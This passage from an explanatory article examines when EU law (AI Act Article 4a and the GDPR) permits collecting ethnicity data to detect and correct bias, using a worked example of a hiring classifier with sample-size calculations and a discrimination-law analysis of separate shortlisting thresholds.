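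Van Bekkum concludes that a provider may need the exception even to produce synthetic data. Synthetic data can still reduce the risk, because the provider can then delete the real sample and let more people work with the synthetic one. But synthetic records may reveal more about real people as they better preserve rare combinations of characteristics.

Anonymised data are more promising for measurement, because a table of totals is enough to calculate a gap between groups. They don't help if nobody recorded the applicants' groups, or if the totals describe a different population, as with the Dutch students.

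### Separate answers for detection and correction

Whether a sensitive attribute is strictly necessary depends on what the developer wants to use it for. Suppose a lender can choose between reweighing, which requires every past applicant's ethnicity, and adversarial reweighting, which doesn't require ethnicity data. If adversarial reweighting reduces the disparity about as well, the lender will struggle to show that it needs ethnicity data for training.

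But the lender has to compare results for the groups to know that it works as well, because adversarial reweighting helps on some datasets and not on others. If an attribute-free method is effective, the lender has less reason to use ethnicity to correct a disparity, but almost as much reason to use it to measure one.

Van Bekkum's reading of the case law suggests that data collected to detect bias are not automatically available to correct it, or vice versa, because the test favours precise and narrowly targeted measures. For example, a developer who needs 1,000 records to detect a disparity would need a separate justification for collecting 100,000 to correct it. A developer might argue otherwise because Article 4a mentions "bias detection and correction" together.

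A range of possible gaps, like the one Ramineni and colleagues calculated for Adult, sometimes proves that a disparity exists. The developer would then need the sensitive attribute only to learn the disparity's exact size and check the correction. If the range is as wide as it was for their simulated lenders, it could not reasonably count as effective detection. A developer could calculate the range first and include it in the records that Article 4a requires.

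### Measuring a hiring classifier

The AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe a typical system, which they studied with staff of an Italian bank. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

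Suppose an employer uses such a system for 100,000 applications a year, of which 20,000 come from ethnic minorities. The system shortlists 25% of majority applicants and 15% of minority applicants. The employer does not know this, because it has never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

The employer needs ethnicity data or a good substitute to detect the gap. National statistics describe the population rather than the applicants, and surnames would misclassify some people in ways that may be related to the system's scores. Unless a statistics office can supply totals for these applicants, the employer has a strong argument that it needs ethnicity data to measure the gap. Ruohonen reaches a similar conclusion about ethnicity in recruitment, provided the developer meets the six conditions and the GDPR's other rules. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper also expects companies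 to use Article 4a to test hiring systems.

The employer does not need everyone's ethnicity, however. The table gives the usual 95% margin of error for random samples of different sizes, assuming everyone sampled answers.

| Applicants sampled | Expected number from minorities | Margin of error on the 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | About 12 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | About 6 points |
| 4,000 | 800 | About 3 points |

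By recording the ethnicity of 1,000 people, or 1% of applicants, the employer could usually distinguish the gap from zero with confidence, but a sample of 250 would be too small. It might justify a sample of 4,000 if it needed to know whether a correction had halved the gap. It would also need a larger sample to examine several minorities separately, because each group is smaller than all of them combined.

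If the employer waits to ask until applicants know their results, those on the shortlist may be more willing to answer. If they were twice as likely to answer, the shortlisting rates among people who answered would be 40% and 26%, and the gap would appear to be 14 points. Asking people in the sample when they apply avoids this error, though some may still refuse. The employer can keep the answers away from recruiters and combine them with the results later.

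These figures can be used to test for demographic parity. Testing for equal opportunity would require the employer to know which applicants would have done the job well, and it finds that out only for the people it hires. It could compare applicants whom experienced recruiters judged qualified, but those judgments may be biased, and more ethnicity data would not solve this problem.

The employer may also be in a better legal position to run this test than the provider. Van Bekkum read the old exception as covering only biases in the data used to develop a system, not those that come from the model or from the way people use it. Article 4a still ties providers of high-risk systems to the same duty to examine data, but the part that covers deployers has no such link. Limiting providers to biases in the data would be odd, though, because they can hardly judge whether their data are likely to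 cause discrimination without looking at the results.

### Correcting the hiring classifier

Once the employer has found the gap, the provider can look for causes that it can remove without knowing anyone's ethnicity. The system may penalize foreign qualifications because it fails to recognize them, in which case the provider could improve how it reads CVs. The system may also have learned to imitate past recruiters who favoured majority applicants. If so, the provider could choose a different label.

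The provider could also build several versions that are about equally accurate. The employer would test each one on its sample, report the gaps and confirm the best result on a second sample. This method uses ethnicity only for measurement, and the provider receives no individual's data. If this narrows the gap enough, training on ethnicity is probably not strictly necessary.

If a substantial gap remains, the provider has a better case for using reweighing or reductions. It would then need the ethnicity of everyone in the training data, which may be many times more people than the sample. Because of the ban on sharing, it could not take the employer's records and would have to find another lawful source. The provider's records should show which less intrusive methods it tried and how large a gap they left.

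Some providers have no such choice. In the system that Punzi and colleagues study, the provider uses another company's language model without training it further, so it cannot reweigh the training data. It can change how it extracts information from CVs, which model it uses or how it calculates the scores, and it needs the sensitive attribute only to check the effect of these changes.

### Using ethnicity to decide who makes the shortlist

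The employer could close the gap directly by setting a lower threshold for minority applicants. To shortlist 23,000 people as before, it would accept 23% of each group. Another 1,600 minority applicants would make the shortlist and 1,600 majority applicants would lose their places. To apply the thresholds, the employer would need the ethnicity of all 100,000 applicants every year.

The employer could describe separate thresholds as bias correction, but they require data on ethnicity for as long as the system runs. The conditions in Article 4a suggest a temporary use, with the data deleted once the employer has corrected the bias. The employer would also have to show that no method that leaves ethnicity out of individual decisions could be effective.

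Discrimination law is a further obstacle. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a group. An employer can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means. Direct discrimination is much harder to justify and does not require intent.

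A majority applicant who scored above the minority threshold and below the majority one could argue that the employer rejected them because of their ethnicity. EU law gives member states some room to allow positive action that compensates for disadvantage, and the employer would have to rely on those rules. Article 4a could not protect the employer, because it permits organizations to process ethnicity data but does not permit them to treat applicants differently because of ethnicity.
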